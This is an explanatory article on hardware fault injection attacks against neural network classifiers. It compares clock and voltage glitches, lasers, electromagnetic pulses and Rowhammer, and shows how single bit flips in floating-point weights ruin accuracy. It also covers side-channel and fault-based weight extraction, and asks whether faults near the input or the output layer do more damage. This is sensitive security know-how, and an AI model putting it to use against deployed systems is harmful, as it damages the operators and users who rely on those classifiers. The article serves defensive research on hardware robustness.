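# Hardware Fault Attacks on Neural Networks: Which Layer Matters Most

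## How a classifier runs on a chip and what a fault changes

A hardware fault attack makes a correct program give a wrong result by disturbing the chip that runs it, without changing the program's code. For example, the attacker might briefly lower the supply voltage or fire a laser pulse at the chip so that it computes or stores a wrong value. Security researchers call this fault injection, and they first used it against encryption. Breier and Hou (2022), in *How Practical Are Fault Injection Attacks, Really?*, trace the field to 1997, when a team showed that faults could break an implementation of the RSA cipher. Neural networks became a target about twenty years later. An attacker who targets a neural network usually has no key to steal and wants the network to give wrong outputs.

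In *DeepLaser*, Breier, Hou and colleagues (2018) fired a laser at a microcontroller (a small computer on a single chip) while it ran a neural network. They advised an attacker who does not know the network's weights to inject faults as close to the output layer as possible. The value of this advice depends a good deal on what the fault hits and how long it lasts, and both depend on how the network is stored and run on the chip.

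### From an image to an answer

Take a grey picture of a handwritten digit, 28 pixels by 28, from MNIST, a standard collection of test images. To the chip it is a list of 784 brightness values. The network that Breier and colleagues simulated in 2018 passes this list through four hidden layers and then an output layer of ten neurons, one for each digit. A neuron is a short calculation. It multiplies each of its inputs x by a weight w, adds up the products and adds one more number, the bias b:

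z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Training sets the weights and biases, and after training they stay fixed. The neuron then puts z through an activation function, and the result is its activation, which depends on the picture and which the chip computes afresh every time. Without an activation function a stack of layers would amount to one big weighted sum. Three functions come up again and again in this field:

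| Function | Formula | Output for z = −2 | Output for z = 2 | Possible outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, z) | 0 | 2 | zero and above, no upper limit |
| Sigmoid | 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) | 0.12 | 0.88 | between 0 and 1 |
| Tanh | 2 / (1 + e^(−2z)) − 1 | −0.96 | 0.96 | between −1 and 1 |

Modern networks usually use ReLU. In the 2018 network, the first three hidden layers had 500 ReLU neurons each, and the fourth had 15 to 80 neurons using whichever function the team wanted to attack. These layers are called "fully connected" or "dense" because every neuron takes in all the outputs of the previous layer. Larger image classifiers start with convolutional layers instead, where each neuron takes its input from one small patch of the image and the same weights are used for every patch. The resulting grid of activations is called a feature map.

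The output layer produces ten raw scores, the logits. Softmax turns them into probabilities:

softmax(z)ᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z₁₀))

Suppose there are only three classes, with logits of 4.0 for "3", 2.5 for "8" and 1.0 for "5". Softmax turns these into 78.6%, 17.5% and 3.9%. It never changes the order of the classes, because a larger logit always has a larger exponential and every exponential is divided by the same sum. If only the answer is needed, the chip can skip softmax and use argmax, which picks the class with the highest score. Here the answer is "3", and the margin, the gap between the highest logit and the next, is 1.5. A fault that changes the logits without closing that gap does not change the answer.

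### Where the numbers sit and how long a fault lasts

A microcontroller has two main kinds of memory. Flash keeps its contents when the power goes off. SRAM, the working memory, loses them, but the processor can write to it quickly. The processor core also has a few registers, which hold the numbers it is currently using. *Neural networks on microcontrollers* (2019) describes the usual layout, in which weights are stored in flash with the program code because they never change, while activations have to go into SRAM because they are produced as the network runs. *MicroNets* (2020) tried keeping the weights in SRAM too, but this increased speed by only about 1% and left less room for activations. Recent measurement studies such as *Evaluating the Energy Efficiency of NPU-Accelerated Machine Learning Inference on Embedded Microcontrollers* (2025) and *Power-Performance Characterization of TinyML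 Systems* (2026) describe the same layout.

With 50 neurons in its fourth hidden layer, the 2018 network has 919,060 weights and biases but computes only 1,560 activations and logits per picture.

Phones, servers and graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most large networks) keep their data in DRAM, a dense type of memory outside the processor. In a data centre, according to *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019), the operator usually loads the model into memory once, and its weights then stay constant while it answers many requests.

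How long a fault lasts depends on what it changes. A fault in an activation is transient, because the chip uses the wrong value for the current picture and overwrites it at the next one. A skipped instruction is usually transient too, since the processor fetches the instruction again next time and runs it properly. A fault in a weight is persistent. Nothing in normal operation rewrites the weight, so the fault affects every later picture until someone reloads the model.

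The rule has exceptions that matter when reading experiments. In *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models*, Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues (2021) aimed a laser at flash memory while the processor was reading from it. The processor received a wrong value, but the stored value did not change. An attacker could use this to fault a weight for a single reading, so a fault in a weight is not always persistent. Conversely, a fault in SRAM can persist. According to *MicroNets*, a block of this working memory holds settings that stay in place from one picture to the next, and a fault there would presumably last until a restart. Whether a fault persists depends on whether the chip writes the value again before using it.

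### Ways of causing a fault

Most chips run on a clock. At each tick, storage cells capture whatever value the logic feeding them has produced, and designers allow just enough time between ticks for the logic to settle. In a clock glitch, the attacker inserts a tick too early, so the cells capture an unfinished result. In a voltage glitch, the attacker lowers the voltage, which slows the logic so that it hasn't settled by the normal tick. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in their survey *SoK*, treat the two as one method because experiments found that they produce identical faults. Both are cheap and can be precisely timed, but they disturb the whole chip at once, and the attacker normally needs access to the power line or the clock. Some processors let software adjust their voltage and frequency, and Breier and Hou list several attacks on these processors that need no physical contact.

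An attacker can hold a small coil over the chip and send an electromagnetic pulse through it. The changing magnetic field induces a voltage in the circuits underneath, which can flip bits or corrupt an instruction. The pulse affects only a small area, though usually more than one bit, and the attacker doesn't have to open the chip's package. A laser is the most precise of the common tools. Its light frees electric charge in the silicon and can change a single chosen bit, but the attacker has to open the package first, which sometimes destroys the chip.

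Rowhammer needs no equipment, only code running on the same machine as the victim. A DRAM cell stores a bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so the memory has to refresh it regularly. A program that repeatedly reads neighbouring rows of cells speeds up the leak until some bits flip before the next refresh. Manufacturing determines which cells are weak enough to flip, so an attacker who wants to change a particular weight has to get it stored in one of those cells.

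| Method | Precision | Physical access | Equipment cost (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock or voltage glitch | a chosen moment, but the whole chip | usually | 50 to 600 |
| Electromagnetic pulse | a chosen moment and a region of the chip | yes, with the package closed | 4,000 to over 10,000 |
| Laser | down to one bit | yes, with the package open | 500 to over 50,000 |
| Rowhammer | single bits, only in weak DRAM cells | no | none beyond a computer |

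Liu and colleagues estimated the costs. They also quote success rates of 1.4% for glitches, about 2% for electromagnetic pulses and close to 100% for lasers, but each rate comes from a different experiment, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures.

Rowhammer has changed most in the last two years. In 2019, Hong and colleagues could only simulate it against neural networks, using a database of flips that others had recorded in real memory chips. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete graphics card. It reported only eight flips across the four memory banks tested, but a single flip was enough to cut the accuracy of five well-known image classifiers by 56% to 80%. In September 2026, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reported 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four Nvidia cards, and harmful flips on a card even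 with its error-correcting memory switched on. The need for physical access therefore no longer does much to protect a network in a shared data centre.

A fault's effect on a network depends on the fault model, which describes what the fault does and where it can occur. Breier and Hou list the common models, including the bit flip, the bit set or reset (which forces a bit to 1 or 0), the random byte and the instruction skip. *SNIFF* (2020) adds the instruction change, where one instruction turns into another. Tajik and Ganji (2020), in *Artificial Neural Networks and Fault Injection Attacks*, connect these faults to the parts of a neuron. An attacker has to disturb memory to alter weights or biases, but can use timing glitches to target the multiplications, additions and activation function.

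Simulations cover only some hardware faults. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) points out that flipping bits in a simulated network cannot reproduce a fault that sends the processor to the wrong place in its program, or a pulse that hits whatever data are moving across the chip at that moment. Simulated results about layers therefore depend on the fault model the researchers chose.

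### What a flipped bit does to a number

The same flip can be trivial or ruinous depending on how the chip writes its numbers down. The standard 32-bit floating-point format uses one sign bit s, eight exponent bits e and 23 mantissa bits m:

value = (−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × 1.m

Hong and colleagues give the example of 0.15625, which is 1.25 × 2^(−3). Flipping the sixteenth mantissa bit changes it in the sixth decimal place, but flipping the highest exponent bit turns it into 1.25 × 2^125, or about 5 × 10^37.

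Switching the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 adds 128 to the exponent, which multiplies an ordinary number by 2^128. That bit is 0 for any number smaller than 2 in size, and most trained weights lie between −1 and 1, so nearly every weight in a floating-point network is open to this flip. (For a number from 1 up to 2, the flip gives infinity or "not a number", a code for an invalid result.) A flip from 1 to 0 in the exponent can only shrink a number, so a weight smaller than 1 in size changes by less than 1. Flipping its sign bit changes it by less than 2. In the five networks where Hong and colleagues compared directions, every flip that removed more than a tenth of the accuracy went from 0 to 1. The laser faults that Dumont and colleagues produced in flash memory also went only from 0 to 1, the dangerous direction for these numbers.

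Logits are often larger than 2, in which case the highest exponent bit is already 1 and flipping it would shrink the score almost to zero. Flipping a lower exponent bit can still raise the score. Breier and colleagues calculated in 2018 that one such flip turns 2.43 into 622.08, a factor of 256.

The 16-bit version of the format has five exponent bits, and flipping the highest from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536. The weight of 0.15625 would become 10,240, which is far less than 5 × 10^37 but still much too large beside neighbouring weights that are all smaller than 1.

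Many small chips avoid floating-point numbers and store each weight as an 8-bit integer from −128 to 127. A scale factor S and an offset Z connect the integer q with the real weight r:

q = round(r / S) + Z

Suppose the weights run from −1 to 1, with S = 1/127 and Z = 0. Our 0.15625 becomes the integer 20. The worst single flip hits the top bit, worth 128 steps, and gives −108, or about −0.85 as a weight. The error is roughly half the whole range, but no flip in the integer can push the weight outside that range. A fault in S would be worse, since it rescales every weight that shares it. The same kind of limit applies to 4-bit integers, which run from −8 to 7 and represent weights more coarsely.

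Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026) observed this difference on a real memory chip in *The Weight of a Bit*. Before an electromagnetic pulse, one block of floating-point weights ranged from −1.04 to 0.76. Afterwards it ranged from about −3.4 × 10^38 to 3.3 × 10^38, near the limits of the format, because the pulse had often set every bit in a byte to one. A comparison between two layers means little if one was tested with floating-point weights and the other with integers.

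### What the attacker knows and wants

The least informed attacker knows nothing about the network. A better informed one knows its architecture, meaning the number and types of layers and their activation functions. The best informed also knows the weights. Learning the architecture may be easier than it sounds. In 2018, Breier and colleagues cited work that identified a network's activation function from the chip's power consumption or electromagnetic emissions. They expected the weights to be harder to get, so they used a random fault model, in which the attacker knows what a fault does but cannot choose which neuron it hits. The attacker can still choose the layer, at least roughly, by timing the pulse, because the chip works through the layers in order.

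An attacker's control over which bit flips matters as much as knowledge of the network. Hong and colleagues distinguish a "surgical" attacker, who can flip a chosen bit, from a "blind" one, who cannot control where a flip lands. They tested 20,000 weights at a time from VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, and found that for 42.1% of those tested, flipping the highest exponent bit removed more than a tenth of the network's accuracy. A surgical attacker who knows nothing about the network can therefore succeed up to 42.1% of the time by flipping that bit in an arbitrary weight. A blind attacker, whose flip could land on any of a weight's 32 bits, succeeds about 1.3% of the time by their conservative estimate, and knowing every weight would not raise that figure.

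An attacker may also know more about some layers of a network than others. Companies often build a classifier by copying the early layers of a public model and training only the last part themselves. Anyone can download the public model and study the copied layers, but the layers near the output stay private. In that case the attacker knows least about the region that the 2018 advice recommends.

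An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack succeeds only if it produces the wrong answer the attacker chose, or harms the class the attacker chose. In the three-class example above, a fault that lowers the logit of "3" by more than 1.5 is enough for an untargeted attack. If the other logits stay the same, getting "5" requires raising its logit by more than 3.0 to pass both of them. Often the attacker also wants every other picture to be classified correctly so that nobody notices, which makes the attack harder still.

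Nearly all the physical experiments so far have been untargeted. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) lists seventeen earlier experiments, fifteen aimed at misclassification and two at copying the model, and classifies none as targeted. Two of the seventeen are marked with an asterisk, and definitions of "targeted" vary. In one of those two, the attackers made the chip pass over a class they chose but did not control which class it output instead, so the attack was targeted under the wider definition.

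### Two measures of damage

Studies of transient faults usually report how many inputs the network gets wrong. Breier and colleagues, in their 2018 simulation, put random faults into the fourth hidden layer and counted what share of 800 pictures came out misclassified. Studies of persistent faults damage the stored weights first, then run a whole test set through the damaged network and report the accuracy. Hong and colleagues express the result as a relative accuracy drop:

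relative accuracy drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

A network whose accuracy falls from 98% to 49% has a relative drop of 0.5. *The Weight of a Bit* reports accuracy itself rather than the relative drop, measured on 4,096 images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

Results for transient and persistent faults are both given as percentages, but the same percentage means far more harm when the fault is persistent. A transient fault that succeeds 10% of the time causes one wrong answer for every ten faults, and the attacker has to keep injecting them. If a persistent fault lowers accuracy by ten percentage points, a single injection spoils about one answer in ten from then on.

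Counting changed answers also gives a different result from measuring lost accuracy. Suppose a network gets 90 pictures out of 100 right, and a fault then turns 12 right answers wrong and 5 wrong answers right. Seventeen answers have changed, but accuracy has fallen by only seven points. Even a network reduced to guessing scores about 10% with ten classes and 0.1% with a thousand, so a ruined MNIST classifier keeps about a hundred times the accuracy of a ruined ImageNet one.

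The biggest obstacle to determining which layer matters most is that studies caused very different amounts of damage, and a layer that looks fragile under one amount may not under another. Hong and colleagues changed one bit. In 2018 the simulated attacker faulted 5 or 15 neurons in a layer that had at most 80. In 2026 a single pulse at the most sensitive spot on the memory chip corrupted about 15% of the bytes, and the researchers swapped damaged blocks of up to four megabytes into one part of a network after another.

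A layer's size also matters when the attacker cannot control where a fault lands. In the 2018 network with 50 neurons in its last hidden layer, the first hidden layer holds 43% of all the weights and biases, while the output layer holds only 510 of them, or 0.06%. A random flip in the stored weights would land in the output layer only about once in 1,800 tries, however much damage it would do there.

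## The argument for striking close to the output

Breier and colleagues went through the network from input to output, asking what an attacker would gain from a fault at each point. They saw little use in faulting the input and could not get the output layer to fail in a useful way. That left the hidden layers, and they had to decide which one to attack.

### The reasoning of 2018

A fault in the input layer changes one of the numbers that make up the picture before the network processes it, which has exactly the same effect as editing the picture slightly. Editing a picture costs almost nothing, while a precise fault takes expensive equipment, so an attacker would normally just edit the picture.

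Breier and colleagues assumed that outsiders don't normally know how the hidden layers are built, so an attacker who causes a fault there cannot predict which class the network will output. The fault may still produce a wrong class, which is enough for an untargeted attack.

The output layer looks best on paper because it has one logit for each class. An attacker who can flip a bit in the register that holds a particular logit can raise it above the others and so choose the answer. But when the team fired their laser during the softmax calculation, the chip returned either nothing at all or invalid values, and they could not tell what the fault had done. (Other teams have since attacked softmax and argmax on real chips.)

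The researchers assumed that the attacker does not know the weights and so has no reason to prefer one neuron to another, which is why they used a random fault model. Among the hidden layers, they recommended striking near the output because they expected the impact to be highest there.

The random fault model follows from not knowing the weights, but the choice of layer does not. Breier and colleagues gave no calculation to support that choice and cited no earlier result. Their experiments could not settle it either, because the network on their chip had only one hidden layer and their simulation put faults only in the last of four. Their results show that faults in the last hidden layer can cause wrong answers, but not that the same faults would do less harm in an earlier layer.

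Even a direct comparison of the layers in that network would have been hard to interpret, because they differ so much in size. Fifteen faults hit only 3% of the 500 neurons in the first hidden layer, but between 19% and 100% of those in the fourth, depending on the version of the network. If the last layer had proved more fragile, the reason might have been its small size rather than its position.

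The advice to strike close to the output has some intuitive appeal because an error in the last hidden layer goes straight into the logits, and no later hidden layer can cancel it. But an error in an early layer of a fully connected network reaches every neuron in the next layer and may grow as it spreads.

### Timing, tolerance and the case for the input

Dumont and colleagues reviewed the same options three years later and favoured the input as the target. They agreed that the final layers are a logical target, but they thought softmax was the wrong part to hit because it rescales the scores without changing their order. They suggested that an attacker might do better with the weights or biases of the last hidden layer. Their main objection was that the time a network needs to reach its final layers varies from one input to the next, so an attacker who fires after a fixed delay will often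 miss.

They gave no figures for this, but *CSI Neural Network* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2018) reports timings for activation functions on the same model of 8-bit microcontroller as the 2018 laser experiment. One ReLU took between 5.9 and 6.1 microseconds, depending on its input, and one sigmoid took between 152 and 222. In the laser experiment, a single instruction lasted 0.0625 microseconds. At that clock speed, one sigmoid neuron can shift everything after it by about 1,100 instructions, and one ReLU neuron by about three. The objection is therefore much stronger for sigmoid networks than for ReLU networks, which are now more common, although the small delays add up over hundreds of neurons and the timing of other operations can vary too.

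An attacker who chooses neurons at random can accept any neuron in the layer but still has to hit an instruction whose loss helps the attack, and some of the activation functions ran to more than 2,000 instructions. In the sigmoid function, the successful laser faults skipped the step that reverses the sign of the exponent. The researchers' own program also marked when the activation functions were running by raising the voltage on one of the board's pins, and a real attacker might not have that signal.

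An attacker can get around the timing problem in at least two ways. One is to monitor the chip as it runs. *SNIFF* measured the electromagnetic emissions of a 32-bit microcontroller running a small network and distinguished each layer, and even each of the 20 multiplications inside one neuron. With this much detail, an attacker could time the pulse from a recognizable operation near the target instead of from the start of the run. The other way is to change stored weights, for example with Rowhammer. These faults persist, so the attacker can introduce them at any time before the network reads the weight.

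Dumont and colleagues also argued that hidden layers absorb many faults. They relied on safety researchers' studies of how networks cope with accidental hardware errors. Trained networks tolerate much random damage, especially if their training included dropout (switching off random neurons) or data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images). From the 2018 simulation, Breier and colleagues likewise concluded that an attacker must fault at least half the neurons in the chosen layer to succeed more than half the time. But this is an argument against random faults in any hidden layer, and it doesn't favour early layers over late ones. It may favour the last hidden layer, where the fewest layers remain to absorb the error.

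The remaining target is the input. Dumont and colleagues pointed out that many small devices take their input from a camera or another sensor, so the attacker may have no picture to edit. Without that easier option, the attacker has more reason to inject a fault into the input data. This weakens the 2018 argument but doesn't defeat it, because an attacker can sometimes change what the camera sees. The same paper mentions graffiti on a road sign as an example.

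To show how little an input fault has to change, they tested a ResNet, a common type of convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes. They used an existing search method, the one-pixel attack, to find ten sensitive pixels in a picture of a horse. Then they tried every bit flip in those pixels and found 19 that made the network misclassify the horse. In two other pictures, a single flipped bit made the network classify a deer as a cat and a truck as a ship. They did all this in software, without a laser, and left a full evaluation for later work.

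The attack's success rate depended mostly on the search for sensitive pixels. A CIFAR-10 pixel has three eight-bit colour values, so the ten chosen pixels hold 240 bits, and 19 of the 240 possible flips (about 8%) succeeded. The whole picture holds 24,576 bits. If those 19 were the only harmful flips, flipping a random bit in the picture would succeed about once in 1,300 tries. The true rate may be higher, since the other pixels were not tested. Many pictures also have no single pixel that is sensitive enough. Dumont and colleagues put the success rate of the one-pixel attack at around 30% on CIFAR-10, compared with more than 95% for a method that may change up to ten pixels.

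To find the sensitive pixels in a picture, an attacker has to run the network, or a good copy of it, on that picture many times, and the same pixels may not matter in the next picture. Input faults are worth considering when the pictures come from a camera, but the attacker then usually doesn't know exactly what the next picture will be, so it is hard to know which pixels to target.

### What measurements reveal about a private network

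Both sides of this argument depend on what the attacker can find out. A side channel is a physical trace of a computation, such as the time it takes, the power it draws or the electromagnetic signal it gives off. Batina and colleagues used side channels to reconstruct whole networks in the same year as the laser experiment. Shivam Bhasin and Dirmanto Jap worked on both papers.

They began with the architecture. Multiplications and activation functions leave different patterns in the electromagnetic signal, so they could count the neurons by looking at a recording. The duration of each activation function then gave away its type:

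| Activation function | Shortest time (microseconds) | Average | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5.9 | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| Tanh | 51.9 | 184.9 | 210.7 |
| Sigmoid | 152.2 | 189.1 | 222.1 |
| Softmax | 724.4 | 813.7 | 877.2 |

Sigmoid and tanh have similar averages, but their times vary with the input in different ways, which is enough to tell them apart.

Finding a weight takes more measurements. The attacker feeds the network known numbers, and the chip multiplies each one by the secret weight and stores the product. On these chips, the signal is stronger when the stored number contains more 1s. For each candidate weight, the attacker calculates the product for every input and counts its 1s, then chooses the candidate whose counts best follow the measured signal. Once the attacker has all the weights in the first layer, they can calculate its outputs, which are the inputs to the second layer,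 and repeat the process through the last layer. Batina and colleagues used 1,000 recordings for each weight they tested and recovered it to within about 0.01, in one case getting 0.890625 for a true value of 0.89. Their networks were tiny, with at most three hidden layers of six, five and five neurons.

Later work suggests that the architecture is easy to get. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia and Xiao (2021) held a $3 magnetic sensor against a graphics processor's power cable and recovered the detailed layout of the network it was running. Some attacks don't require physical access. *On Implementation-level Security of Edge-based Machine Learning Models*, a survey by Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, describes DeepRecon, a program that shares a processor with the victim and reconstructs the architecture from how the two compete for fast memory. Its developers could not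 get the weights this way. A Rowhammer attacker in a data centre might likewise know the layers but not their weights.

Progress on weights has been real but uneven. *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021) describes an attack that recovered models from three types of microcontroller with simple power and timing measurements. Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024), in *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, went much further in size and copied a fully connected network with 1.7 million parameters. They looked for inputs at which a ReLU neuron is just switching between on and off, and used the chip's electromagnetic signal to see which state it was in. At such a point the neuron's weighted sum is exactly zero:

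w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b = 0

Enough of these points determine the weights up to a common scale, which later layers can compensate for. The attacker needs to know the architecture but sees only the predicted class, not the probabilities. The copy gave the same answer as the original on 93.2% of inputs. For a shortened version of MobileNet, a convolutional network designed for small devices, the figure was 88.4%.

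Results on graphics processors are more limited. According to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), the BarraCUDA researchers made about 15 million recordings over ten days to extract weights and biases from an Nvidia Jetson Nano, a small computer with a graphics processor. They knew the architecture and chose the inputs. In *Kraken* (2026), Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues extended this kind of attack to Tensor Cores, the specialised circuits that modern Nvidia processors use for matrix multiplication, but their target had only two convolutional layers. They also picked up signals from a language model a metre away through glass, in what they describe as an exploratory study.

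*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that weights are still hard to get. They simulated the attack under ideal conditions, with no measurement noise, and aimed for a copy as accurate as the original rather than an exact one. A network with eight layers took 5,000 recordings and one with 11 layers took 20,000. For ResNet-18, which has 21 layers to extract, 200,000 recordings were not enough. The same method needs fewer than ten noise-free recordings to recover an AES key.

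Deep layers are difficult for two reasons. A classifier discards detail as it goes, so the values reaching its later layers vary less and give the attacker less to correlate with. Floating-point rounding also hides small differences between candidate weights, especially when a long sum has grown large. When Qaiss and colleagues added noise at roughly the level of the BarraCUDA measurements, they recovered only 33.9% of the first layer's weights and 1.74% of the second layer's exactly, using 12.24 million recordings of a trained network. They attribute much of BarraCUDA's better result to its target, an untrained network with random weights, and to its use of the true earlier values when extracting each new weight.

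Networks that use integers may be easier to copy. Jap, Breier and colleagues (2024), in *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models*, simulated an attack on an 8-bit version of GoogleNet, an image classifier with 6.8 million parameters. Each weight had only 256 possible values, and the copy's accuracy came within one percentage point of the original's. But they assumed the attacker had already recovered the earlier layers and so knew the inputs to every neuron. Qaiss and colleagues found that much of the difficulty lies in recovering those layers.

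The 2018 premise has held up better for some networks than for others. An attacker with physical access can probably learn the architecture and activation functions of most networks, and can recover the weights of a small one on a microcontroller. In a deep floating-point network, the attacker recovers the early layers' weights first, and the weights near the output usually stay secret longest. The random fault model is therefore most realistic near the output, where Breier and colleagues wanted to use it.

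An attacker may not need exact weights, though. Coqueret and colleagues used their two copies to make adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to cause a wrong answer, and 95.8% and 96.7% of these also worked on the originals. Copies that good could presumably also help an attacker find sensitive pixels or neurons to fault, but Coqueret and colleagues did not try this.

### Using faults to learn the last layer

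Faults can also reveal weights. *SNIFF* (short for "sign bit flip fault") considers a partly copied network of the kind described earlier, built on a public model so that only a new output layer is private. The attacker can therefore calculate that layer's exact inputs. The attacker also sees the final probabilities and can flip the sign of any single product of an input I and a weight w in that layer.

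Let z be the probability of one class before the fault, y its logit and B the sum of the exponentials of all the other logits. From the softmax formula,

1/z − 1 = B / e^y

Flipping the sign of the product I × w lowers the logit from y to y − 2Iw and leaves B alone. If z′ is the probability after the fault, dividing the new equation by the old one removes both B and y, and only the weight is unknown:

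w = (1 / 2I) × ln[(1/z′ − 1) / (1/z − 1)]

In the earlier example with three classes, "3" had a logit of 4.0 and a probability of 78.6%. Suppose one input to this neuron is 2 and its secret weight is 0.5. The product is 1, so flipping its sign lowers the logit by 2, to 2.0, and the probability falls to 33.2%. Putting the two probabilities and the input into the formula gives the weight, 0.5. The same method works for a bias, with I set to 1.

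The attacker needs one successful fault for every weight and bias, which means 20,490 faults for a ResNet-50 with a new layer of ten classes and 250,890 for VGG-16. The researchers simulated the faults in software with 64-bit numbers and recovered every parameter with an error of at most 10^(−13). An attacker would need far less precision to copy the network's performance, since weights correct to two decimal places already gave the same test accuracy. In 2024, Jap and colleagues still described exact recovery by faults as having worked for only one layer of a network built this way.

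An attacker who sees the probabilities can learn much of this without any faults. The logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities equals the difference between their logits, which depends linearly on the known inputs. For the ResNet-50 above, 2,049 suitable pictures would be enough to solve for the differences between the classes' weights, which fully determine the network's answers. They don't give the weights themselves, because adding the same number to all ten weights of one input leaves the probabilities unchanged. The weights themselves matter to someone planning a fault, because flipping a weight's sign changes it by twice its value.

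The method is somewhat circular as preparation for another attack, because anyone who can hit a chosen multiplication in the last layer 20,490 times has already solved the timing problem and may be able to change the answer with the same faults. In the example, the sign flip left "3" with a logit of 2.0, below the 2.5 of "8", so the network already gave the wrong answer.

### When the weights are public

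Sometimes the attacker does not need to extract a network's weights because they are already public. VGG-16, ResNet-50 and most of the other models that *SNIFF* started from come pretrained with public software libraries, and a device may run one of them unchanged. The attacker can then download every weight and test faults on a copy. Horvath and colleagues note that if a company has retrained only part of an open model, the attacker has to extract only the part that changed.

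Public weights don't improve a blind attacker's aim, so a random fault model can still describe the attack correctly. But the attacker no longer needs a general rule about which layer to target, because they can simulate random faults in each layer of the actual network and choose the one where the faults do the most damage.

| Target | Knowledge needed | Control over the result | Difficulty of timing | Claimed effect |
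|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | the picture, and the network or a good copy to test it on | depends on which harmful flips the search finds | lowest, because the input is there from the start | no more than editing the picture (Breier and colleagues); one well-chosen bit can change the answer (Dumont and colleagues) |
| Hidden layers | none for random faults; weights or a good copy to choose neurons | little without the weights | rises with depth, most of all with sigmoid or tanh | highest in the last hidden layer (Breier and colleagues, untested against other layers); many faults needed (Dumont and colleagues) |
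| Output | which logit belongs to which class | highest, if the attacker can change a chosen logit | highest for a transient fault | a chosen wrong answer in theory, but no valid output from faults in softmax (Breier and colleagues) |

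## How an error grows or shrinks on its way to the output

Whether Breier and colleagues were right to prefer the last hidden layer depends on what happens to an error on its way to the output. A short calculation shows whether an error in that layer changes the answer. An error in an earlier layer must first pass through other layers, each of which may shrink or enlarge it.

### When a fault in the last hidden layer changes the answer

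Let h₁, h₂, … hₙ be the outputs of the last hidden layer. Each class has its own weights for these outputs. To compare the correct class A with a rival class B, subtract B's weights from A's. This gives one weight difference d for each neuron, and if the two classes have equal biases, the gap between their logits is

gap = d₁h₁ + d₂h₂ + … + dₙhₙ

Unequal biases only add a constant. Now suppose a fault changes each output hᵢ by an error eᵢ, which is zero for the neurons it misses. The gap then moves by

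shift = d₁e₁ + d₂e₂ + … + dₙeₙ

The network switches from A to B when the shift is negative and larger in size than the gap. With more than two classes, the same test applies to every other class. The margin is the gap to the nearest one, but a fault can also make the network switch to a class that was further behind.

If three neurons output 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 and their weight differences are 1.0, −0.5 and 0.4, the gap is 2.0 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.7.

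| Fault | Gap between A and B | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | A |
| First neuron set to zero | −0.3 | B |
| Second neuron set to zero | 2.2 | A |
| Third neuron set to zero | 1.5 | A |

An attacker who zeroes one of these neurons at random succeeds one time in three. Zeroing the second neuron raises the network's confidence in the right answer, because that neuron pushed the output toward B.

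The direction of an error therefore matters as much as its size. Flipping the highest exponent bit of the third neuron's output changes 0.5 to about 1.7 × 10^38, but A still scores higher than B because the neuron's weight difference is positive, so a larger output favours A. An equally large error in a neuron with a negative weight difference would make the network choose B.

### The same error three layers earlier

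Suppose instead that the error of 2.0 occurs three layers before the last hidden layer, and that each layer it crosses multiplies its size by the same factor g, called the gain. The error reaches the last hidden layer with a size of 2.0 × g³.

If each layer halves the error, an error of 2.0 shrinks to 1.0, then 0.5, then 0.25. Even if all of the remaining 0.25 falls on the first neuron, the gap only drops from 1.7 to 1.45. An error of 2.0 in the last hidden layer was enough to zero that neuron and change the answer, so the late fault is worse in this network.

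If each layer multiplies an error of 2.0 by 1.5, the error grows to 3.0, 4.5 and finally 6.75. If all of it reaches the second neuron, that neuron's output rises from 1.0 to 7.75. The gap drops by 3.375, to about −1.7, and the network answers B. An error of 2.0 made directly in that neuron would have left a gap of 0.7, and the network would still have answered correctly, so here the early fault is worse. For this neuron, the early fault starts to change the answer at a gain of just under 1.2 per layer.

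Whether early or late faults matter more therefore depends on the gain of the layers between them. A real layer's gain varies with the picture, the size of the error and which neurons the error reaches.

### What shrinks an error

ReLU removes many errors. If a neuron's weighted sum is −3 and an error raises it to −1, the output is zero either way. Sigmoid shrinks large errors but never removes an error entirely. An error that raises its input from 2 to 5 raises its output only from 0.88 to 0.99, and no error can change the output by more than 1.

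An error's chance of reaching the next layer also depends on where in the layer the fault occurs. *Single-Event Upset Analysis of a Systolic Array based Deep Neural Network Accelerator* (2024) examined an accelerator (a chip designed for neural networks) that rounds each weighted sum and then applies ReLU. An error that occurs before rounding may disappear with the digits that rounding drops. An error between rounding and ReLU can disappear only if the value is negative, and an error after ReLU goes through neither step.

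Pooling layers, which many image classifiers use to shrink their feature maps, can also discard errors. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small block. In a block containing 3, 2, 1 and 0, an error that changes the 1 to 2.5 has no effect, but one that changes it to 100 passes through at full size.

Clipping limits those large errors by capping every activation. ReLU6, for example, is a ReLU capped at 6. *Fault-Aware Design and Training to Enhance DNNs Reliability with Zero-Overhead* (2022) recommends placing ReLU6 before normalisation so that one corrupted value cannot distort the normalisation statistics. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ranger, which restricts values to their usual range, made eight networks 3 to 50 times more resilient to transient faults.

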